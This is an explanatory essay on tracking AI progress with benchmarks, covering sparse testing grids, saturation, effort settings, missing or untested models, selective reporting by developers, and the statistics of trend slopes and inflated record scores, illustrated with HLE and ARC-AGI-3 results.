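# Tracking AI progress by testing many frontier models often

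## What it takes to measure AI progress with benchmarks

Researchers measure AI progress mainly with benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and anyone can compare models by running it on each of them. Testers repeat this as new models come out, and people use the scores over time to estimate how fast AI is improving.

In practice, the series has gaps. Testers run most models on only a few benchmarks, test some models months after release, and never test others. They also switch to harder benchmarks once the best models have mastered the old ones. Testing many leading models often on the same benchmarks would close many of these gaps, but it would be expensive.

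### Models, scores and settings

Most of these models are large language models, which are programs that developers train on huge amounts of text and that can answer questions, write code and operate other software. A frontier model is a model at or near the highest capability available when its developer released it. OpenAI's GPT-4 was a frontier model in March 2023, but OpenAI's small, cheap GPT-4o mini was not one in July 2024, even though *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts its capability slightly above that of the original GPT-4.

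A score is the number that the scoring rule gives for one model, usually the percentage of tasks it got right. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has 2,500 questions from more than a hundred academic subjects. About a quarter are multiple-choice, the rest require a short exact answer, and a second language model checks each reply against the known solution (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, *Humanity's Last Exam*). Even simple rules can produce odd scores. Blind guessing earns 25% on GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option science questions, but Epoch AI, a research institute that runs and collects benchmarks, recorded 13% to 15% for three models that lost points because they wrote their answers in the wrong format.

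A leaderboard is a public table that ranks models by score. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs one that covers 734 models. Its page *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* puts that model, which Anthropic released in November 2026, in first place with 65 points on an index of nine benchmarks.

The "max" in that entry is an effort setting, which controls how much a model reasons before it answers. *Behold Mythos!*, a report from DeepLearning.AI, lists five levels for the earlier Claude Fable 5, from low to max. More reasoning costs more and usually raises the score. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports an exception on FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether a code change is good enough to merge into a real software project. Fable 5.2 cost an average of $6.72 a task at High and $44.70 at Max, but it scored lower at Max than at Xhigh, the setting just below.

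A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools and runs its steps during a test. It may let the model search the web or run code, return the results to it, and keep an attempt going for hours. According to Anthropic, earlier Claude models struggled with the video game Pokémon FireRed even with extra helper tools, while Fable 5 finished it with a minimal, vision-only scaffold. A scaffold can also change a score a lot. Fable 5 had a strict pass rate of 29.8% on GDP.pdf, a set of 100 prompts about real documents, and Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, reports 72.7% with an internal scaffold and 87.6% with Python tools. Scores are therefore hard to compare unless they are reported with the scaffold and effort setting used.

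### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer tells them apart. This can happen well below 100%, because some benchmarks contain faulty questions. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic considered GPQA Diamond saturated at 94%. Whether a benchmark is saturated also depends on the scoring rule. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) presented 544 prompts that people find easy. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, so by that measure the benchmark was close to saturated when it was published. When they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of a question, the same five averaged 85.8% and differed by as much as 12 points.

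HLE was created because leading models had saturated earlier benchmarks. By early 2025, they scored above 90% on MMLU, an older test of general academic knowledge. To make HLE much harder, its organizers tested every proposed question on several leading models and rejected those the models could answer. About 13,000 questions passed this filter, and human reviewers then narrowed them down further. The low starting scores were therefore partly a product of the design, and Phan and colleagues warn that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress. The best model on the full set, OpenAI's o1, scored 8.0%. OpenAI's o3-mini, tested only on the questions without images, scored 13.4%. The organizers thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of 2025.

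| Date | Model | HLE without tools | HLE with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | o1 | 8.0% | – |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% |

Mythos Preview's 64.7% is 57 percentage points above o1's 8.0%, but Mythos Preview had tools and o1 did not. According to the *Humanity's Last Exam* page in an online copy of the Mythos Preview model card, "with tools" meant in April 2026 that the model could search the web, open pages and run code, with known sources of HLE answers on a blocklist. Tools raised its score by about 8 points. Without them, the gain over o1 was 49 points in roughly 15 months.

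Later gains on HLE may look smaller even if models keep improving at the same pace. Once a model has solved two-thirds of a test, the remaining questions are mostly hard ones, so equal gains in percentage points may not reflect equal gains in capability. When scores are within a few points of the ceiling, they will no longer measure progress. Epoch AI says benchmarks tend to saturate in one to three years. Replacements for HLE are already in use, such as HLE-Diamond, a refined version included in the Artificial Analysis index. Its scores do not continue the old series.

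### The model-benchmark grid

No benchmark stays useful forever, so measuring a long trend takes many of them. The results fit naturally in a model-benchmark grid, a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark. Most cells are usually empty.

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), by Liang, Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford University, was the first large attempt to fill such a grid. It covered 30 prominent models from 12 organizations and 16 core "scenarios", each a task in a given domain and language. On average, earlier work had tested each model on 17.9% of the scenarios, or about 86 of the 480 cells. This count was generous because it included results from any later paper and under any test conditions. Some scenarios had no results for any model, and several models had no public results at all. The original papers on two major models, Google's T5 and an early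 Anthropic model, shared no datasets.

The Stanford team then ran the tests itself, under the same conditions for every model. This cost about $38,000 in fees to commercial providers, plus computing time for the open models. Coverage rose to 96.0%, or about 461 cells. The remaining cells are empty because of technical problems with particular models.

A complete grid of results becomes incomplete as it grows, because each new model adds an empty row and each new benchmark adds an empty column. For example, if ten models and four benchmarks join a complete grid of 30 models and 16 benchmarks, the number of cells rises from 480 to 800 and coverage drops to 60%.

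Three years later, benchmark results were about as sparse as they had been before the Stanford project. Ho and colleagues, most of them at Epoch AI, collected 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks to put them all on one scale. Those scores cover 19.5% of the 6,802 possible pairs of model and benchmark, or between seven and eight benchmarks for the average model, even after the team dropped every model with three or fewer scores. Another version of the data, which Epoch AI used for its capability index, has 1,123 evaluations of 147 models on 39 benchmarks, which is 19.6% of the possible pairs. These percentages are not strictly comparable with Stanford's 17.9%, because the Stanford team chose its benchmarks first and then looked for results, whereas Epoch AI gathered benchmarks that already had some.

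Filling some of the empty cells would add little information. Ho and colleagues point out that GPT-2, a model from 2019, would score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, and that o1 and its successor o3 would probably both ace WinoGrande, an old test of common sense. But leaving such cells empty creates a pattern in which old models are tested on old benchmarks and new models on new ones. A few rows from the scores that Epoch AI published for three mathematics benchmarks show this pattern. GSM8K consists of school word problems, and OTIS Mock AIME imitates a competition for strong high-school students.

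| Model and release date | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 92% | 1% | – |
| Llama 2-70B (July 2023) | 70% | – | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | – | 7% | 1% |
| GPT-4o mini (July 2024) | 91% | 7% | – |
| o1, medium effort (December 2024) | – | 73% | – |
| o1, high effort (December 2024) | – | – | 9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | – | 53% | – |
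| GPT-5, high effort (August 2025) | – | 91% | 27% |

Another complication is that each effort setting is in effect a separate model. Of the two rows for o1, the medium-effort row has only the competition score, and the high-effort row has only the FrontierMath score.

### Few dates, few models, little overlap

The location of the gaps in a grid matters more than their number, and a density of 19.5% does not show where they are. A grid can be sparse in three ways, and each distorts a trend differently.

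A benchmark series can have few test dates. The HLE series above has only two, about 15 months apart, and any number of curves could pass through them. The fullness of a results grid doesn't show how often models were tested. The Stanford results of 2022 filled nearly every cell in a single round of testing. Plotting them by model release date could give a trend up to 2022, but that round doesn't cover any later models. To keep a series going, someone has to test each new model. Epoch AI's *A more systematic and transparent AI benchmarking hub* (2025) describes a system that can often add a model's results on the day it is released, and notes that other databases go long periods without updates or are no longer maintained.

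A benchmark may get new results every month and still cover only a handful of models, perhaps from one or two developers, so one unusually strong or weak model can distort the whole trend. The missing models may also be important. Liang and colleagues, for example, had no results for Google's PaLM and DeepMind's Gopher, though they expected both to be quite accurate.

Benchmark data can also have little overlap, meaning that few benchmarks have scores from the same models. If the 1,324 scores in the Epoch AI data were spread across the grid at random, two models would share only 1.4 benchmarks on average (38 × 0.195²). In practice, models from the same months tend to share more than that, and models from different years fewer. In the data behind the mathematics table, 41 model versions have a GSM8K score, but only five of them also have one on OTIS Mock AIME, and none has one on FrontierMath.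 Those five are also weak evidence of how GSM8K and OTIS Mock AIME compare in difficulty, because they scored between 82% and 92% on the first and between 1% and 7% on the second, and scores are least informative near the top or bottom of a test.

### What people want to know from a trend

Test results from two dates far apart are enough to estimate the average rate of AI progress, if the scores are on the same scale. Saturation makes this difficult, because a benchmark that could measure the models of 2023 may be too easy for those of 2026. Comparing the two periods then depends on having models that were tested on both older and newer benchmarks.

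Detecting a speed-up in progress is harder than measuring average speed, because a speed-up is a difference between two speeds. For three scores *s*₁, *s*₂ and *s*₃ measured at equal intervals Δ, the average speed is (*s*₃ − *s*₁)/2Δ and the change in speed is (*s*₃ − 2*s*₂ + *s*₁)/Δ. If every score has an independent random error of the same size, the error in the change in speed is √12, or about 3.5, times the error in the average speed. The same data can therefore be enough to estimate the average speed well but not to show whether progress has sped up, and frequent testing helps most with the second question.

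Determining which model leads requires testing rival models on the same benchmarks, at about the same time and with comparable settings. Developers' launch tables are a poor substitute. Franzen reports that in Anthropic's comparison for Fable 5.2 and its sister model Mythos 5.2, one of the two led on 13 of 15 lines. But Anthropic had picked the tests, several lines had no score for Google's competing Gemini 4 Carbon, and on FrontierCode 2.0 Fable ran at Xhigh effort and Carbon at Medium. The lead was probably real, since Artificial Analysis gave Fable 65 points and Carbon 59 on its own index, but its size is much less certain.

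The last question is how far open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, trail proprietary ones, which stay on the developer's servers. In 2022 Liang and colleagues found a consistent gap in accuracy between open and other models on all core scenarios, and cautioned that new releases could widen or narrow it. People usually want to know the gap in months, meaning how long ago a proprietary model first reached the best open model's current score. Measuring that requires results for old proprietary models and new open ones on the same benchmark. The benchmark must not be saturated, or both will score near the maximum and the gap will seem to have closed. In Epoch AI's mathematics data, the GSM8K results are mostly for open models from 2023 and 2024, and the FrontierMath results are mostly for proprietary models from 2024 and 2025, so neither set is much use for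 measuring the lag. Epoch AI's policy of testing older and smaller models along with the newest, both open and proprietary, helps supply some of the missing results.

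## How gaps in testing distort a trend

Charts of AI progress usually plot each model's score against its release date. If nobody tests a model, its point is missing, and the line through the remaining points can mislead readers about when models reached a given level, how fast they are improving, or how good the best one is.

### Dating a level of capability

Suppose testers run the newest models every *g* months, and the best score is below some level in one round and above it in the next. A model first reached that level sometime between the two rounds, so the date is uncertain by *g* months. Estimating the date as the midpoint keeps the error within *g*/2 months. If every date in the gap is equally likely, the typical error is *g*/√12, or about 1.7 months for half-yearly tests.

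The size of the error from a gap in testing depends on how fast models improve. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, tracks each model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled human needs for tasks that the model is predicted to complete with 50% probability. In November 2026 METR estimated that this horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace it grows by a factor of 2^(*g*/3.6) in *g* months, so in six months it grows 3.2-fold, for example from 8 hours to about 25. Ho and colleagues cite a longer doubling time, an estimated seven months, for the period before 2024.

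| Months between tests | Growth at a 7-month doubling time | Growth at a 3.6-month doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1-fold | 1.2-fold |
| 3 | 1.3-fold | 1.8-fold |
| 6 | 1.8-fold | 3.2-fold |
| 12 | 3.3-fold | 10.1-fold |

A testing schedule that was good enough a few years ago is therefore too slow now. To keep growth between tests below 1.5-fold, testers needed a round every four months at the old pace and need one every two months at the new pace.

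Comparing developers is even harder, because both dates are uncertain. If two developers' models pass a level between the same two half-yearly tests, either could have been first by up to six months. The real differences are often smaller than that. In late 2025, the ten best models in Ho and colleagues' data were within about 0.2 units of each other on a scale where the frontier rose 0.55 units a year. That spread equals about four months of progress at that rate, so half-yearly tests could not have shown the order in which their developers reached a given level.

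Late tests do less harm than missing ones. If a model released in June is tested in December, its score is plotted at June, which narrows the gap. But this works only if the model is still available, and the score comes too late for anyone who needed the trend in July.

### The climb on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a good example of how much can happen between two tests. It is a set of turn-based games that come without instructions, so a model has to explore each game, work out the rules and the goal, and plan its moves. The score also depends on how many actions the model needs compared with people. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reports in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that humans can solve all the games.

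At the launch in March 2026, every frontier model the foundation tested scored below 1% (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*). By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 70.3% on the standard setup, and Claude Fable 5.2 led with 81.2% (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). Some models score much higher on a second setup that preserves their hidden reasoning between moves, so the table below uses only standard scores.

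| Date (2026) | Model | ARC-AGI-3, standard setup |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% |
| About 1 June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% |

The March and November scores alone show only that models passed 50% at some point in about eight months. The scores in between narrow this to the 40 days from 24 July to 2 September, at least for the models ARC Prize tested. A straight line from March to November would put the best score at the start of June at about 25%, when it was 1.5%.

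The spring test results showed no sign of the climb. In *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reported 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7, both slightly below the record from March. About four months later, the record was above 60%.

The climb may have been less sudden than it looks in percentages. As models improve, their scores on a benchmark tend to follow an S-shaped curve, which is flat near zero and near the top, and steep in the middle. One way to allow for this is to compare odds, meaning the score divided by its distance from 100%. The odds tripled between March and the start of June, as the record rose from 0.5% to 1.5%, but rose only 2.6-fold between September and November, as it went from 62.7% to 81.2%. On that scale, the early gain of one point was larger than the later gain of 18.5 points. The early gain is less certain, though, because scores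 so close to zero depend on very few successes. *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* also reports that ARC Prize reworded the standing instructions it gives to models around the time of the Opus 4.8 test.

ARC Prize had expected models to need far more actions than people, even in games the models could solve. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* instead describes a "more binary-like pattern", in which a frontier model that has understood a game usually plays about as efficiently as a human. A modest improvement at working out rules could therefore add a lot of points at once. Scores on a benchmark like this may barely change for months and then rise through most of the range in one summer, and testers can't predict when that will happen.

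### Estimating a slope

To estimate the speed of progress, analysts fit a line to the scores and take its slope. Suppose there are *n* scores, evenly spaced over *T* years, and each is off the true line by an independent random error with standard deviation *s*. The standard error of the slope, which is the typical amount by which chance shifts it, is then

SE = *s* / √( *T*² *n*(*n* + 1) / (12(*n* − 1)) )

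The quantity under the root is the sum of the squared distances between the test dates and the middle of the period. Scores near the start and end therefore count most, and a score in the middle doesn't count. Adding a third score midway between two others thus leaves the standard error unchanged. With many evenly spaced scores, the standard error is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of their number.

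In a hypothetical example, the rate of progress on an index doubles from 14 to 28 points a year, and each score has an error of 2 points. An analyst estimates the change in slope, which is truly 14 points a year, by comparing the half-year before the change with the half-year after it. The standard error of this estimate is √2 times that of one slope, because both slopes are uncertain.

| Scores in each half-year | Standard error of each slope | Standard error of the change | True change, in standard errors | Chance of detecting it |
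|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.7 | 8.0 | 1.75 | 42% |
| 6 | 4.8 | 6.8 | 2.1 | 54% |
| 12 | 3.7 | 5.2 | 2.7 | 77% |

The figures in the last column hold if the errors follow a normal distribution and the analyst announces a speed-up only when the measured change exceeds 1.96 standard errors, a common threshold. The analyst would miss a real doubling of the pace more than half the time with two scores in each half-year, and still almost a quarter of the time with twelve.

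Waiting longer helps more than adding tests. If the analyst compares a full year before the change with a full year after it, the change is 3.5 standard errors with only two scores in each year, one at the start and one at the end. Comparing half-years with twelve scores in each gives 2.7 standard errors. If testers collect six scores per half-year throughout both years, the change is 5.4 standard errors. Frequent testing is mainly useful for getting an answer early, which matters a lot if progress is speeding up.

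Testing more after a speed-up cannot fully make up for sparse testing before it. With two scores in the half-year before the speed-up and twelve in the half-year after, the change in slope is 2.1 standard errors, the same as with six on each side. Even an unlimited number of later scores would raise it only to 2.5, because the error in the earlier slope remains.

Epoch AI faced this problem when it analyzed whether AI capabilities have accelerated. It found a speed-up on three metrics but not on WeirdML V2, a test of machine-learning coding. It had only about a year of WeirdML V2 data from before the arrival of reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI warns that this leaves "limited statistical power to detect a break". It also suggests that progress on this test may not have sped up because WeirdML V2 gives models no external tools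 and recent training has not focused on working that way. With so little early data, it is hard to tell whether progress on the test really failed to accelerate.

The formula is also optimistic because it assumes that the errors are independent. Part of each error is random variation between runs, which can be reduced by running the same model again. Another part comes from the model itself, which may be better or worse at this kind of task than its general ability would suggest. Repeated runs don't reduce this part, and models from the same developer may share some of it. Twelve scores for one model at different effort settings therefore provide much less information than scores for twelve different models. The formula also treats the date of the change as known, but in practice analysts have to estimate it from the same scores. Simulations that include this step give a more realistic estimate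 of how soon analysts would notice a speed-up.

### Records and untested leaders

Many charts show the frontier as a running maximum, which is the highest score of any tested model released so far. Missing a model can lower this line but never raise it. When someone tests a better model, the line rises by that model's gain plus the missed model's gain. For example, if each quarter's best new model gains 3.5 points and testers skip one of them, the chart shows six months without progress and then a jump of 7 points.

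Something similar may have happened on ARC-AGI-3 in the summer of 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, and Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked it first on its index that day, nearly 5 points ahead of any other developer's best model. In July, The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* described Fable as "pending testing" on ARC-AGI-3. The programmer Simon Willison noted in early September that it still had no published result. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists scores for it on the two older ARC-AGI benchmarks but none for ARC-AGI-3.

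In the official series, the record rises from 1.5% at the start of June to 7.8% with GPT-5.6 on 9 July, then jumps 22 points in 15 days with Opus 5. Suppose, purely for illustration, that Fable 5, which is missing from the series, would have scored 20% on 9 June. The largest jump of the early summer would then come in early June, GPT-5.6 would not set a record, and Opus 5 would add about 10 points over six weeks. The total gain by late July would be the same, but anyone who used the official series to date a trend break would place it at least a month too late.

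Results from a similar benchmark would not have filled the gap. On ARC-AGI-2, which consists of visual puzzles, Fable 5 scored 89.2%, Opus 5 90.4% and GPT-5.6 92.5%. On ARC-AGI-3, Opus 5 scored almost four times as high as GPT-5.6, though most people would have guessed from the ARC-AGI-2 scores that GPT-5.6 would be the best of the three. ARC-AGI-2 was already close to saturation, and the small differences between its top scores were little help in predicting results on a harder test.

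The same problem could recur with Anthropic's Fable 5.1, which came out on 1 September, one day before GPT-6 Astra, and also has no published ARC-AGI-3 score. Fable 5.1 may have been able to score some of the 32.5 points attributed to GPT-6 Astra in the official series.

An untested effort setting can lower the record, just as an untested model can. ARC Prize ran Claude Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3 only at High effort, not at Max, because the testing window was short (*Claude Opus 5*, 2026). GPT-6 Astra's standard score rose from 54.8% at High to 62.7% at Max. A similar gain for Opus 5 would have put the July record close to 40%.

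Testing more models tends to inflate the record score, because the highest of many scores is partly due to luck. If two equally capable models each have an independent random error of 2 points, the higher score is on average about 1 point too high. With ten such models, the highest is about 3 points too high. A leaderboard that covers more models every year could therefore show a slowly rising record even if the models weren't improving. This bias is small compared with the jumps on ARC-AGI-3, but it would matter on an index that rises 14 points a year. Testers can reduce it by running a record-setting model again and using the average. Analysts can also fit a line to the scores of all frontier models, which uses more data than the records alone and depends less on any single score.

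### Why older and smaller models matter

If testers with a limited budget run only the newest leading models, they can't tell whether a score of 60% on a new benchmark means that the model is very capable or that the test is fairly easy. Older models help because their scores on earlier benchmarks already show roughly how capable they are. If a model that got 70% on last year's benchmark gets 20% on the new one, the new one is harder, and the two scores give an idea of how much harder.

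A model's score is most useful for estimating a benchmark's difficulty when it is near the middle of the range. On the usual S-shaped curve, a one-point error in a score of 98% shifts the estimated difficulty about 13 times as much as the same error in a score of 50%. As the leading models approach the top of a benchmark, weaker models therefore provide the best evidence of its difficulty. In September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra was close to 100% on one of the two ARC-AGI-3 setups, ARC Prize listed Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at 35% and xAI's Grok 4.7 at 10%.

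Testing weaker models doesn't help when a benchmark is so new that even the best models score near zero. Ho and colleagues think their method somewhat overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason, and their error bars for those benchmarks are much wider. Only scores from better models can fix this, and they may lower the difficulty estimates.

Testing older and smaller models also shows how fast followers catch up with the frontier. The 17 October 2026 version of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 5.8% on ARC-AGI-3. In the official series, the first model above that level is GPT-5.6, released 100 days earlier. If Fable 5 could already have beaten 5.8% in June, the lag was at least 130 days. Followers therefore look closer to the frontier than they are when a leading model goes untested, and further behind when a follower does.

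Small models also help separate the causes of progress. Developers get better models partly by using more computing power for training and partly by using it more efficiently. To estimate the contribution of efficiency, Ho and colleagues looked at families of models that a developer had trained at several sizes with the same methods and data. Differences in capability within such a family come from computing power, so the scores show how much capability extra computing power adds. The researchers subtracted this contribution from the progress of frontier models and attributed the rest to better methods.

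Ho and colleagues had enough data for only three model families, all from Meta and each with four models. Their central estimate is that the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year, but this is very uncertain. The LLaMA 2 models alone give a fourfold annual fall, the LLaMA 3.1 models alone give a twentyfold fall, and the plausible range across all three families runs from no improvement to a factor of 50. They are suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it. If testers had run more families of small models on the same benchmarks, it would be easier to tell whether LLaMA 3.1 is an outlier. None of these twelve models was needed to identify the leading model, so a tester interested only in records might well have skipped them.

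### Errors that all models share

Testing more models reduces an error only if the error differs from model to model. Suppose each score has an independent error with standard deviation *s* and a shared error of size *c* that affects every model equally. The average of *n* scores then has a typical error of √(*c*² + *s*²/*n*). With *s* = 2 and *c* = 1, the typical error is 1.4 points for four models and 1.1 for sixteen, and it never falls below 1 however many models testers add.

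An error shared by all models distorts the slope of a trend only if it changes over time or with capability. If badly worded questions lower every model's score by 3 points, the whole line is 3 points too low, but its slope is still correct. Questions with wrong answer keys, however, put a ceiling on a benchmark. The ceiling has little effect on early models, which score far below it, but later models reach it and the trend flattens. An analyst who sees twenty models level off at the same score may take this as strong evidence of a slowdown, even though a single fault in the test affected all twenty results.

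Training aimed at a particular kind of task can bias a trend in the other direction. The three metrics on which Epoch AI found a speed-up mostly cover programming and mathematics. Developers have focused on these fields, partly because a computer can check the answers, so they suit reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards correct results. Epoch AI says the speed-up may be less general in fields where answers are harder to check. ARC-AGI-3 may have a similar problem. Anthropic had not explained the leap by Opus 5, but the news site The Decoder considers targeted data and reinforcement learning plausible reasons. It also reports that other independent tests suggested narrower gains.

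In the same made-up index, if targeted training adds 7 points a year to every new model's score after the change, without making the models better at other work, the measured speed-up is 21 points a year and the general speed-up is 14. With twelve scores in each half-year, the standard error is 5.2. Testing more models would keep shrinking that error, but the bias of 7 points would stay. The extra models could even make things worse, because the analyst would become more confident in the wrong number.

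Adding benchmarks with different faults is a better check on such errors than testing more models on the same benchmark. But a collection of benchmarks can still be biased in one direction. Ho and colleagues think that even their large set is probably biased toward areas such as mathematics and reasoning. They suggest that analysts who worry about this fit the method to a selection of benchmarks they trust, or give more weight to those they consider most reliable. The selected benchmarks still need scores from enough of the same models, though, and dropping the flawed ones leaves fewer results to work with.

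## Which models and scores go missing

Whether a model has a score on a benchmark often depends on how good the model is, so the existing scores in a sparse model-benchmark grid may not be representative. If scores were missing at random, an analyst could just accept wider error bars. But these gaps can also bias a trend, in a direction that depends on why the scores are missing.

In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) gathered public scores from launch posts, model documentation and leaderboards. By May 2026 their table covered 188 models and 316 benchmarks, but only 7.6% of its cells had scores. Popular models on popular benchmarks were over-represented. To make the table dense enough to analyze, they merged near-duplicates and kept only models with at least 15 scores and benchmarks with at least 8. This raised the share of cells with scores to 23.3% but cut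 the number of models to 84. A trend fitted to those 84 describes models that many people wanted to test, which were probably better than average for their time.

### What developers report at launch

Developers run many more benchmarks than they announce, and they choose which results to show. To study this choice, researchers catalogued the benchmarks in the launch announcements of 139 models from 2025. The models came from 11 developers, four Chinese and seven American or European, and 104 were open-weight or fully open-source.

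The announcements featured about 231 benchmarks. Of these, 146 appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 89 for only one model. Even the most common benchmark, the mathematics competition AIME 2025, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements. The researchers also ranked benchmarks by popularity, defined as the square root of the number of developers times the number of models. This keeps a developer with many releases from dominating the ranking.

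| Benchmark | Content | Rank among Western developers | Rank among Chinese developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Science questions | 1 | 8 |
| MMMU | College-level questions with images | 2 | 30 |
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 3 | 3 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing problems in real software | 5 | 5 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming problems | 6 | 1 |

Launch announcements therefore provide little basis for comparing Chinese and Western models outside mathematics and coding. The coding scores are also harder to collect because only 53.7% of the announcements that featured LiveCodeBench presented it as a coding benchmark. Others listed it under headings such as reasoning.

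The catalogue leaves out model cards, the longer technical documents that accompany many releases, so some of the missing results may be public elsewhere. Because it covers only one year, it also can't show whether developers have become more selective.

If developers prefer to publish good results, the published scores make each model look better than it is. Like other errors that all models share, this bias makes a trend too steep only if it grows over time, as it would if developers became more selective. Some omissions are harmless, such as dropping a saturated benchmark.

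There is some evidence against strategic reporting. Ho and colleagues split their benchmarks into those that at least one frontier developer had publicly reported and those that none had, then estimated every model's capability separately from each group. If developers trained for the reported benchmarks or published only flattering results, models should look more capable on the first group, but the difference was not statistically significant. The test could miss some strategic reporting, though, because a mention by one developer puts a benchmark in the first group for all developers. If a company hid a weak result on a benchmark that its rivals report, the comparison would hardly change.

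A second published result for the same model and benchmark would be a more direct check, but few exist. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) examined 49,865 model-benchmark pairs with public results and found that 98.2% had scores from only one party. That leaves about 900 pairs with scores from different parties to compare.

### Models that testers can't reach

When developers withdraw older proprietary models, outsiders can no longer run them on new benchmarks. In *Coresets Before Score Sets* (2026), researchers tried to collect about 1.1 million results on individual questions from 18 frontier models, but 4.3% are missing, partly because some model versions were unavailable. They filled most of these gaps with predictions from a statistical model, and some with the average of the frontier model's other results. An average is a good substitute only if the questions with missing results were about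 as hard as the rest.

Withdrawals tend to make progress look too fast. Open-weight models stay available because anyone can keep a copy, so they are often the only early models left to test on a new benchmark. If they trailed the withdrawn leaders by 5 points on some index, a two-year trend that starts with them is too steep by 2.5 points a year. Artificial Analysis fills some gaps in its index, mostly for older models, with figures that its website labels as estimates. Its data feed doesn't clearly mark them, so an analyst who downloads the series may unknowingly fit the early part of a trend to estimates.

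New models can be unavailable for testing too. Some developers at first open a model only to selected users, and Arena, which runs a large public leaderboard, lists only models that are available to the public or will be within two weeks. Outside testers with early access often have too little time. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, some now have days instead of weeks before a release, and many share a single connection with strict usage limits. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that testers have to stay on the companies' "good side" because the companies grant access voluntarily. Testers also choose which models to test, as METR does for its time horizons. If the best model goes untested, the record lags and then jumps, as it may have done on ARC-AGI-3.

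The largest gap is among the most powerful models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates, who said that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe the unreleased models can be released safely. An Anthropic mathematician used one such model to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI told Mills that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that it may slow down or hold back.

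A public trend can have the right slope if internal models are always the same number of months ahead, but it becomes misleading when that lead changes. If the lead grows from three months to nine over a year, the public models make only six months' worth of progress in that year, and the trend shows half the true speed. If the lead then shrinks back to three months over the next year, they make 18 months' worth, and the trend shows a speed-up that didn't happen inside the companies. Researchers would need measurements from inside the companies to distinguish these cases from a real change of pace.

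### The best of several variants

Near the end of development, a company often has several versions of a model that are about equally good. If it tests all of them and publishes only the highest score, luck inflates that score just as it inflates a leaderboard's record. For *k* equally good variants whose scores have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation *s*, the published score is too high on average by

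*s* ∫ *x* · *k* φ(*x*) Φ(*x*)^(*k*−1) d*x*

Here φ is the standard normal density and Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal error is below *x*. The product *k* φ(*x*) Φ(*x*)^(*k*−1) is the density for one variant having error *x* while the other *k* − 1 have errors below it. The third column below applies the result to a benchmark with 500 tasks and a true success rate of 80%, where *s* is about 1.8 points.

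| Variants tested | Average overstatement, in standard deviations | On the 500-task benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.0 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.1 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.8 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 3.6 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 4.0 points |

Going from one variant to ten adds 1.54 standard deviations, while the next forty add only 0.71.

The last column is an upper limit for a fixed set of tasks. All the variants are tested on the same tasks, so an unusually easy set raises all their scores together and doesn't affect which one scores highest. If the errors have a correlation of ρ, the overstatement is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.75 halves it.

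Variants may also differ in ability, and then the top score reflects quality as well as luck. If their true abilities vary as much as the measurement errors do, the best of ten scores 2.18*s* above the average variant. Half of that, 1.09*s*, is luck, and the rest is a real advantage.

The same effect appears in public rankings. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated it for SWE-bench Verified, which then had 500 tasks and 173 entries. They drew 5,000 random samples of 268 tasks and ranked all the models on each. They measured how much higher each sample's winner scored on that sample than on the full benchmark, then scaled this excess down to estimate it for all 500 tasks. By this estimate, the two tied leaders' score of 79.2% was 0.9 points too high. The record had risen 13 times in 2025, and seven of those gains were smaller than 0.9 points.

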